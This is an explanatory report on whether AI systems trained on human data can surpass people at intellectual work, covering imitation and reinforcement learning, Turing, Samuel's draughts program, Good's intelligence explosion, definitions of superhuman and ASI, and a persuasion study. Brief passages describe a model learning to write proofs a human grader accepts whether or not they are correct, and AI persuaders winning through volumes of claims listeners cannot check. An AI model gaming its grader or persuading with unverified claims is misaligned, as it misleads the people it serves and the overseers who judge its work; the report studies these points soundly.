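# Whether and how fast AI systems could surpass people at intellectual work

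## How machines learn from people, and where the question came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs, and they learned most of that skill from people. Developers train them on text people wrote and examples people labelled, then correct them using people's judgements of their attempts. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained this way can become better than the people it learned from at intellectual work. Intellectual work here means work that produces knowledge, judgement or explanation, such as proving theorems, designing experiments, programming and teaching. In this report, the teacher is whoever supplies a system's examples, labels or judgements, and the student is the system.

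Human pupils often outgrow their teachers, and no field would advance if they never did. But pupils learn from trying things and seeing what happens, as well as from what their teachers tell them. The argument for a limit on machines that learn from people is that a student that copies its teachers perfectly also copies their mistakes, and seems to have no way to learn what none of them knew.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a thought experiment to suggest that training on human writing alone may be enough for an AI to surpass people. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe kept nightly records of the position of Mars. Johannes Kepler later used them to find the law behind the planet's motion, which Brahe never found. Suppose an AI is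 trained on text written no later than 1601 and must predict each entry in Brahe's journal. The better its internal machinery computes planetary motion, the better it predicts, so training favours machinery that can do what Brahe could not. Human writing contains many such records of things the writers could not have predicted.

This shows that copying people does not rule out surpassing them. It does not show that any real training process achieves this. The same page includes this caveat and cites studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

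### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting them.

One example of an intellectual task is proving that there is no largest prime number. In the classic proof, we suppose that a finite list contains every prime, then multiply all the primes on it together and add one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that the list lacks.

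Pretraining, the opening stage, uses an enormous body of text, which will include many versions of this proof. At each point the model assigns its probabilities to the next token, and the training procedure nudges the parameters so that the token the author actually wrote becomes more probable. In symbols, it minimises the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which human writers continue the same text. That is the precise sense in which the student seems tied to its teachers. If one writer in five gets a certain step of a proof wrong, and nothing earlier in the text gives away which writers those are, a perfect predictor puts a probability of one in five on the wrong step.

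Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection. For example, a developer might pay mathematicians to write ten thousand clear proofs and train the model further on those. When asked for a proof, the model then tends to write one in the mathematicians' style, where before it might have produced a forum thread about one. The model now has better teachers, but it is still copying them if the developer keeps the same loss. Researchers call both the original training and this kind of fine-tuning imitation learning, which means training a system to predict or reproduce what its teachers did.

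Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts, without showing it the right answer. For example, a model might write a hundred attempts at proving a theorem in a formal language, of which four pass a program that checks each proof line by line. The training procedure makes the choices that led to those four more probable and the choices that led to the other ninety-six less probable, then moves on to another theorem. This can work even if no mathematician has ever proved the theorem. Passing the checker is a verifiable reward, meaning a reward based on a check that doesn't require expert opinion.

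Developers can also have an expert read a model's attempted proofs and base the reward on which ones she finds convincing. The model then depends on a person again, this time on her judgement instead of her writing, and it may learn to produce proofs in which she finds no fault, whether or not they are correct.

A model can't learn from reward if all hundred of its attempts at a proof fail, because there is no success to reinforce. Even a success provides little information, because a pass or fail is at most one bit about a proof that may be hundreds of tokens long, whereas imitation supplies a target at every token. This is one reason developers of language models usually begin with imitation and use reward afterwards.

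Researchers use benchmarks to test whether a model has improved or has surpassed the people it learned from. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A benchmark for proofs might contain two hundred theorems, and the score might be the share for which a proof checker accepts a proof within an hour. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, anyone can compare this year's model with last year's, or a model with a panel of mathematicians.

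Benchmarks can have several well-known flaws. If the theorems and their proofs were in the pretraining text, a high score may reflect memorization. A faulty scoring rule can reject correct answers. Once several systems solve nearly every problem, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A list of theorems, however hard, also does not test whether a system can judge which theorems are worth proving.

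### Lovelace's remark and Turing's child machine

The argument is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation, with her own notes, of Luigi Menabrea's memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by questions and answers alone. He also tried to answer objections, including Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do.

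He had several replies, some stronger than others. Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, he pointed out that Lovelace was describing the machines she had evidence about, not proving a limit on all machines. The Engine was also universal, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any other digital computer. If even one digital computer can learn, the Engine could have too.

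Turing answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by suggesting that the same may be true of people. He asked who can be sure that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching." He also disputed the claim that machines never surprise us. They often surprised him, he said, mostly because he had worked out in a hurry what to expect. He expected critics to credit such surprises to the observer's mind rather than to the machine.

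But he saw an important mistake behind the objection, the assumption that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Working out the consequences takes effort. Every theorem is in a sense already contained in the axioms, but mathematicians still have to prove it.

Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate might write that much in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution,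 with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause.

Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine should become less likely to repeat what it did shortly before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward, which is essentially reinforcement learning. Turing had tried this on a simple child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

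Turing also saw that if a learner receives only rewards and punishments, the amount of information it gets is limited by their number. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. So Turing also wanted a language in which the teacher could give instructions. Today's training handles the same problem differently, by using imitation first and rewards afterwards.

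Two further remarks in the paper bear on whether a student can surpass its teacher. The paper says the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the machine, which makes it odd to insist that the machine does only what someone knows how to order. It also describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "(or some other criterion)". The criterion matters because a search for the teacher's approval need not go beyond what the teacher can recognise as good, whereas the teacher's ability sets no such limit on a search for valid proofs.

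Turing wondered whether a machine could be like an atomic pile above critical size, so that one idea put in would set off a whole train of others. He called this comparison one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", and did not claim to have proved much. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he went further and said he expected machine thinking, once it had started, to outstrip human powers before long.

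### A draughts program that beat its author

By the end of that decade there was a small working example. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began writing a program to play draughts (checkers, in American usage) in the early 1950s. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program, after only 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

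No computer could search draughts to the end. Samuel put the number of move choices at around 10⁴⁰. His program looked a few moves ahead, at least three in the opening and up to twenty when captures were pending, and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures some feature of the position, such as an advantage in pieces, and each w sets how much that feature counts. The program then worked backwards through the tree of moves, assuming that it would always choose the best move for itself and that its opponent would always choose the move worst for the program. It then played the move with the best resulting score.

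One kind of learning was little more than memorization. The program stored positions it had encountered, along with scores it had calculated by searching three moves ahead. When a later three-move search ended in a stored position, the program could use that position's score, so it was in effect looking six moves ahead. If it stored that result too, it could look even further ahead in a later game.

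The more interesting kind of learning concerned the weights. Samuel supplied an incomplete and partly redundant list of features that he thought might matter, but he did not specify how much each one counted or whether it was good or bad. The program had to learn that from play. Some of this play was against itself, a method that Samuel found especially useful early on and that the Go program AlphaGo used decades later at a far larger scale. He refused to give the program standard openings. He ran it through recorded games by masters only to measure how often its choices agreed with theirs, without assuming that the masters' moves were better, so its skill did not come from copying experts.

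American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* confirms that Arthur Samuel's draughts program began beating him quite early, but beating one man is a modest standard. In a passage reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer says the program could easily defeat novices. The program's fame left the false impression that draughts was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

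Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), still thought the achievement disproved the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He wrote that draughts machines of this kind clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours, which is a little longer than Samuel's own figure. He saw originality in their tactics and even in the weights they settled on.

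Wiener acknowledged the limits of game-playing machines. They were clumsy in the endgame, where they kept using a strategy suited to a fuller board. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of thinking for a long time, though that level might keep rising. He worried about machines' speed, because if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may understand what it is doing only after the damage is done.

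Samuel disagreed in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set.

Samuel's own program supports this point. He had set by hand the rule that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. He observed that if he had reversed this rule, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away draughts, in which players try to lose their pieces.

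Samuel and Wiener were arguing about different things. Samuel was right that the program's aim came from him. But the weights did not, since he did not know them, and they were a large part of what made the program the better player. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of the program's goal and learning procedure but not of its knowledge of the game, and knowledge is what matters in asking whether a student can surpass its teachers. Wiener's fear was about control, which the argument over skill could not settle. Samuel never changed his mind, and in later comments on Wiener's work he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

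### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the idea much further. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) judged that Turing's article had probably helped to prompt some of the programming work on learning machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that people still cite.

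Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop that condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer to right in expecting it to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, since today's language models are artificial neural networks, but that doesn't show that such networks will meet his definition.

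The definition requires a machine to surpass every person at every intellectual activity, but the argument includes little about how a machine would do so. It would have to become better than its teachers at one activity, then at all the others, and the explosion depends on the later steps coming quickly. Whether each of these three things would happen is a separate question, and Samuel's program shows how much the answers can differ.

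Can a student exceed its teachers? The program did, at draughts, against one man.

In this case, surpassing people at one task did not carry over to others. Samuel wrote that his approach required reprogramming for each new application. He thought that a randomly connected network, taught by reward and punishment, should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical devices of that sort were a long way off.

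Samuel's program surpassed him after about a working day of machine time, but he had spent several years of spare-time work getting it ready for that day. An estimate of how quickly AI could surpass people depends heavily on which of these periods one counts.

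## What it means to be superhuman at a kind of work

In this report, a system is superhuman only if it is better than a named group of people, on named tasks, by a named measure. Arthur Samuel's program played better draughts than Samuel, judged by who won. That claim is modest, but it specifies a person, a task and a measure. "AI is superhuman at medicine" doesn't specify which people, which tasks or which measure. One doctor might accept it because a program reads X-rays more accurately than the average radiologist, and another might reject it because the best diagnosticians still do better with a patient in the room, even if the two agree about every fact.

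Whoever claims that an AI system is superhuman at a kind of work chooses the tasks it is judged on, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the claim is only as general as that choice. The word "human" is also vague. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, so "human-level" has no fixed reference point and amounts to a sociological comparison. This is true of the phrase on its own, but the comparison can be quite exact once someone specifies which people it covers and what tools they may use.

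### Four grades of better

Even when we have named the people, there are several ways to be better than them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four. Write a for the true answer to a question, m for the machine's answer and hᵢ for the answer of person i, who is one of n people. E[…] is the average over all the questions. The machine's error is E[(a − m)²], and each grade requires this error to be no larger than a certain threshold:

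- weak, the average person's error: (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²]
- medium, the error of people's averaged answer: E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²]
- strong, the best person's error: minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²]
- super-strong, the error of the best person on each question: E[(minᵢ |a − hᵢ|)²]

The last formula needs absolute values, which Cunningham's version lacks. Without them, the minimum is the most negative miss, however large.

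Suppose the true answer to each of two questions is 0. Person A answers 1 and 3, and person B answers −5 and −1.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | −5 | −1 | 13 |
| Averaged answer | −2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Closer of the two | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The average person's error is halfway between 5 and 13, so the four thresholds are 9, 2.5, 5 and 1. A machine with an error of 4 beats both A and B, but averaging their two answers gives a smaller error than the machine's. A report that a system "outperformed every expert" can therefore be true even when the same experts, pooled, would have outperformed the system.

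In this example the medium grade is harder to reach than the strong one, but that isn't always true. A's answers were too high and B's were too low, so averaging cancelled much of the error. If B's answers were 5 and 1 instead, each person's error would be the same as before, but both would err in the same direction. Their averaged answers would be 3 and 2, with an error of 6.5, and A would do better alone. Whether the crowd beats its best member depends on whether people's mistakes point in different directions, which can't be determined from their individual scores.

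Some of the other thresholds do have a fixed order. The average person's error always equals the error of the averaged answer plus the spread of people's answers around that average (9 = 2.5 + 6.5 in the original example). The spread can't be negative, so the medium threshold is never higher than the weak one. The super-strong threshold is never higher than the strong one, but it can be easier to reach than the medium. For example, if A is always 1 too high and B is always 1 too low, their averaged answer is exactly right, but even the closer of their two answers is off by 1.

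Cunningham thinks that a machine trained to copy people can easily reach the first three grades, and he finds the fourth the interesting one. The fourth grade and the strong grade both depend on how many people are in the sample. Adding a person may produce a new best but can't make the old best worse, so a larger sample can only lower the threshold. A claim that a machine is better than the best human therefore means little unless we know how many people it was compared with.

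### Ranking machines against individuals and against whole fields

Cunningham's grades compare errors, whereas *Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), ranks machines by the share of people they outperform. The researchers wanted a precise definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use loosely for a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

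| Level | Standard | Examples limited to particular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
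| 5, Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, a program that translated Basque poorly would outrank nearly everyone.

A system reaches a level overall if it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put chatbots such as ChatGPT at Level 1 overall, though at Level 2 for short essays and simple code. They use the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system at Level 5 overall. Such a system outperforms every person, including the best, so Level 5 corresponds roughly to Cunningham's strong grade. Level 5 doesn't require the system to outperform people who work together.

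*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard. Both papers come from Google DeepMind and have Shane Legg as an author. The new paper defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is Level 2 in the table. Genewein and colleagues expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks already, since today's models are far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others. They define ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It must outperform the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its most brilliant member or through teamwork. Comparing an ASI with a group avoids having to decide whether it is one individual or many, since it might consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel.

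Other definitions use different people as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a category called top human-expert dominating AI, which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who agree on everything a system can do may therefore still disagree about whether it has reached AGI.

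To give their rough notions some grounding, Genewein and colleagues draw on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The score of a system π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the system can expect to earn on the task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. This settles the tasks and the measure and leaves people out entirely. In principle we could work out the score of a median person and of a large group of experts, and see where a machine falls. In practice nobody can compute the score for anything. Genewein and colleagues use it mainly to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which AGI and ASI are far apart and need no sharp boundary.

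*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using human intelligence as the standard for AI. It treats human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities and proposes to measure how quickly and efficiently a system acquires important new skills. That might well be a better target for engineers, but determining whether AI systems can surpass the people they learn from requires comparing them with those people.

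### People with better tools

Comparing machines with people is also difficult because the human standard rises as technology improves, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. A scientist with a computer and a good library can do more than the same scientist without them. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task.

One definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. That group is about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts have only the technology, textbooks and training of 2010, which keeps the standard fixed and means they couldn't solve the problem by building an ASI first. The system must also finish sooner than the experts, perhaps ten times sooner or more.

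They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against it partly because it could be a much higher bar, if people can use AI to greatly amplify their own abilities. The name also wrongly suggests that people would have no role, when someone would still have to get the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

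The 2010 standard has the advantage of being fixed, but nobody can run the experiment. It would take twenty thousand experts working for ten years, or 200,000 years of labour, on one problem. A judge would have to guess what they would have achieved, or look for problems on which a real field spent a decade without making progress.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether people being compared with machines should have tools, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern assistance technology, because that driver is the realistic alternative. To judge whether a system has surpassed the people it learned from, it seems better to compare it with people who have no tools. If those people can consult a similar system, a tie may only mean that they copied its answers.

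### Quality, speed, cost, breadth and reliability

A machine can outperform people by being faster, cheaper, more versatile or more dependable, as well as by being more accurate, which is what "better" has mostly meant so far. Under the definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), superhuman general-purpose AI may surpass people in generality, quality, speed or other measures. These advantages often occur together, and it is easy to report one as another.

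Of the ways to be superhuman, speed is the easiest to mistake for quality. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. A thousand copies of a mediocre translator can translate a library in days, but the translations will still be mediocre. For some work the average quality doesn't matter, because enough attempts will include a good one and an easy test can identify it, but it matters a great deal when no such test exists.

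A claim that an AI system can do something is incomplete without a budget, because the cost of running a system can change even when its ability doesn't. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. If that continued, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. The answers would be no better, but far more people could afford them.

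Breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Morris and colleagues use only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. The criticism is fair, since most of today's language models are much more general than Samuel's draughts player but far from able to do everything.

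An average score can hide how reliable a machine is. A machine that is off by 2 on every question has a mean squared error of 4, and so does one that is exactly right on 99 questions out of 100 and off by 20 on the last. All of Cunningham's grades therefore treat the two alike, but few people would use the second to calculate drug doses. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but no higher, because it also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a mistake that a much weaker human artist would not make. They added that it might be only "Competent" in ordinary use, because most people found it hard to write prompts that got the best results.

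### A calculator, a chess program and a proof

Cunningham dates the machine victory over people at arithmetic to 1642, the year of Pascal's mechanical calculator. A careful clerk with enough paper and patience gets the same answers, but the calculator still meets all four of Cunningham's grades because his conditions allow ties. Its advantages are speed, low cost and the ability to do the millionth sum as reliably as the first. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 because it isn't AI, so their scale doesn't record that it outperforms everyone. Superhuman performance at a task therefore need not involve anything we would call intelligence. It also depends on which tools people are allowed, since a calculator outperforms a person only if that person doesn't have one too.

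Cunningham's formulas are hard to apply to chess because they require the true answer to each question, and nobody knows the best move in most positions. The results of games can be used instead. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, the year Cunningham gives for chess. Morris and colleagues nevertheless place Deep Blue at Level 4 and reserve Level 5 for the later programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. They describe such placements as approximate, but the distinction is sensible because a narrow match victory over one opponent is weaker evidence than a long record of beating everybody.

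The standard of Genewein and colleagues gives an odd result for chess, because their imaginary experts have the technology of 2010, when chess programs could already beat the best players. A program that beats every unaided human might therefore lose to the group, which could play the moves its own program recommended. Whether the first program counts as superhuman depends on whether those recommended moves count as the group's own work.

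Chess is also unusually simple because one player's gain is the other's loss. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes that "superhuman" is less clear in games where both sides can gain or lose together. If a negotiator pushes a supplier to her lowest price and she then refuses to deal with him again, he hasn't obviously outperformed a negotiator who accepted a higher price. The paper's definition therefore requires a superhuman system to outperform a model rational player in at least one game and lose to that player in none. Human experts must also not judge its strategy below average in any game, so the measure again depends partly on human opinion.

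A program can measure the correctness of a mathematical proof very well by checking each step, but the result is only ever valid or invalid. All valid proofs that there is no largest prime are equally valid, so once a person has proved the theorem, a machine can match that proof's correctness but not exceed it. The machine could still find a proof faster, or find a shorter or clearer one, though somebody would have to judge which proof is clearer.

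To surpass people on correctness, a machine has to prove something that nobody has proved. But people may still have been capable of proving it. Generations of mathematicians may have tried and failed, or no one may have been interested enough to spend an afternoon on it. Counting new theorems, such as those in the hundreds of AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI has released, doesn't separate these cases. The standard of ten years' work by a large field is useful here because it takes account of how hard people would have tried.

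### Reading comprehension, where people decide what is true

Cunningham lists 2019 as the year computers matched the best humans on version 1.1 of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. But people wrote the answers that count as correct. He argues that this is nearly unavoidable for language, because a sentence has a certain meaning roughly when the average person believes it does. If the correct reading is the one people share, a machine can't surpass people collectively at reading.

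Suppose, in the earlier example, that the right answers are defined as the averages of A's and B's answers, −2 and 1. The averaged answers then have an error of zero, so no machine can beat them. But A and B now have an error of 6.5 each. A machine that reproduced their average exactly would beat both of them and seem superhuman, although it had only reported their joint opinion more consistently than either could. Cunningham suggests this as one explanation for machines' high scores on such tests. His other explanation is that experts wrote the answers while amateurs supplied the human score.

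In content moderation, too, the correct decision about a post is whatever a majority of paid raters decides, or what a senior employee concludes after reflection. A program can therefore be more consistent than an individual moderator, but it is wrong by definition whenever it disagrees with that majority or that employee.

The rule has some exceptions even for language. Repeating the word "buffalo" can produce a grammatical English sentence that almost nobody understands without help, and a machine that had learned the rules of grammar might work it out. Cunningham doubts that such sentences matter much in practice. Long arguments may be a more serious exception. Turing observed that people who know a fact don't automatically know its consequences, and a contract can commit its signers to something none of them noticed when they read it.

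Image recognition is a different problem, although people supply the labels there too. Whether a photograph shows a dog depends on what was in front of the camera, and everyone who looked at the picture may have got it wrong. To avoid relying on these labels, Cunningham proposes taking new photographs of things we have already identified, or blurring old photographs until people can no longer tell what they show. A machine could outperform everyone on such a test, whereas a benchmark that treats people's labels as correct would mark it down whenever it was right and they were wrong.

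### Persuasion

Persuasion also depends on what people think, but researchers can measure whether someone has changed her mind without having anyone judge who argued better. Cunningham reviewed the studies available in 2023 and found that language models wrote about as persuasively as the average person, with no clear sign that they were ahead.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion against much stronger human opponents. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The platform randomly assigned each participant to a person or an AI system and did not reveal which. A typical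 conversation lasted 14 minutes. To separate persuasion from the effect of merely chatting, the researchers subtracted the change in agreement among participants who had talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Laypeople selected by a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
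| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | about 13 |

The human side had advantages. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

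No individual did better than the AI average either. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average. This meets Cunningham's strong grade, at least for the people in the study. Nobody can tell whether the AI reached the super-strong grade, because each conversation happened only once and a different debater might have done better with that participant.

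In the most informative test, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI match the debaters' message length and pace. Without this limit, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the limit, the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters, and the estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The AI argued about as well as some of the best debaters in the world at equal length and pace, and had pulled ahead of them by saying more.

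The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across both human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, so a persuader can score well on this measure without being right, and identifying a superhuman adviser would require a different measure.

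In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI increased them by 21.3%.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied about the policy issues, typically ten months after first taking part, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on new donations.

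The AI beat individual experts who typed every message by hand to strangers. The platform disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped the debaters from pasting in answers they had prepared. Since the AI's lead came from the volume of what it wrote, letting debaters paste prepared answers or share the research and typing with a team might have reduced it. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that the result could differ in spoken conversation or when the listener already knows and trusts the persuader.

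## Whether a learner that copies its teachers can exceed them

The argument that imitation learning has a ceiling is short:

1. Training pushes a model towards giving the answers its teachers would give, and towards nothing else.
2. A model that matches its teachers perfectly performs exactly as well as they do.
3. So however long the training goes on, the model can't become better than its teachers.

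The opening premise fairly describes the loss that language models minimise, but it doesn't follow that a model can perform no better than its teachers. A model with many teachers can match them collectively without matching any one of them. Matching their probabilities doesn't determine which answer the model gives, or what it says about questions that none of them answered. In practice, a model also never matches its teachers perfectly, which may be an advantage if what it fails to copy is mostly their mistakes.

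Copying may also be a disadvantage. Cunningham notes a well-known problem with copying behaviour one step at a time. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of good drivers, who almost never drift onto the verge. If a small error takes the program there, it has few or no examples of how to get back, so its next error will probably be larger. The program can therefore end up driving much worse than its teachers, even if it copies them closely while it stays on the road.

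### Sampling from the experts or taking their vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of the ceiling argument and then found a way around it. They define transcendence as the case in which a model trained only to imitate several experts scores higher than the best of them. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, and let R(f) be the average score of anyone who answers according to f. A trained model f̂ transcends its k experts if

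R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

They consider an ideal student, with unlimited data and the ability to learn any pattern, and assume that each question is equally likely to go to any of the experts. The loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the experts':

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model answers by plain sampling, it gives each answer in proportion to its probability. This is equivalent to picking an expert at random for each question and repeating her answer, so the model's score is the average of the experts' scores. That average can't be higher than the best expert's score, so under these assumptions the ceiling argument is correct about sampling.

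But we don't have to sample answers at the probabilities the model learned. Language models have a setting called temperature, written τ, which usually makes the chance of giving an answer proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the answer's learned probability. At τ = 1, the chances equal the learned probabilities. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, lowering τ to 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31, and lowering it to 0.1 changes them to about 0.98 and 0.02. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to taking a vote among its teachers.

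Zhang and colleagues proved that if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best expert, then sampling at any low enough temperature does too. This doesn't guarantee that the most probable answer will be right. In the simplest case where the method works, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes gives a random one instead. Her mistakes are scattered across different answers, so the best answer is always the most probable. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that a system that predicts human mistakes need not be prone to them.

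Voting can fail when experts make the same mistake. Suppose that each chess position offers two plausible moves, and that in ordinary positions every expert finds the better one 60% of the time. In a share f of positions, the worse move looks more natural, and each expert finds the better one only 40% of the time. An expert's overall score is then 0.6(1 − f) + 0.4f, or 0.6 − 0.2f, and a model that samples moves as often as the experts play them gets the same score. A model that always chooses the most probable move is right in every position except the misleading ones, so it scores 1 − f.

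| Share of misleading positions (f) | Each expert, or a model that samples | Most probable move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
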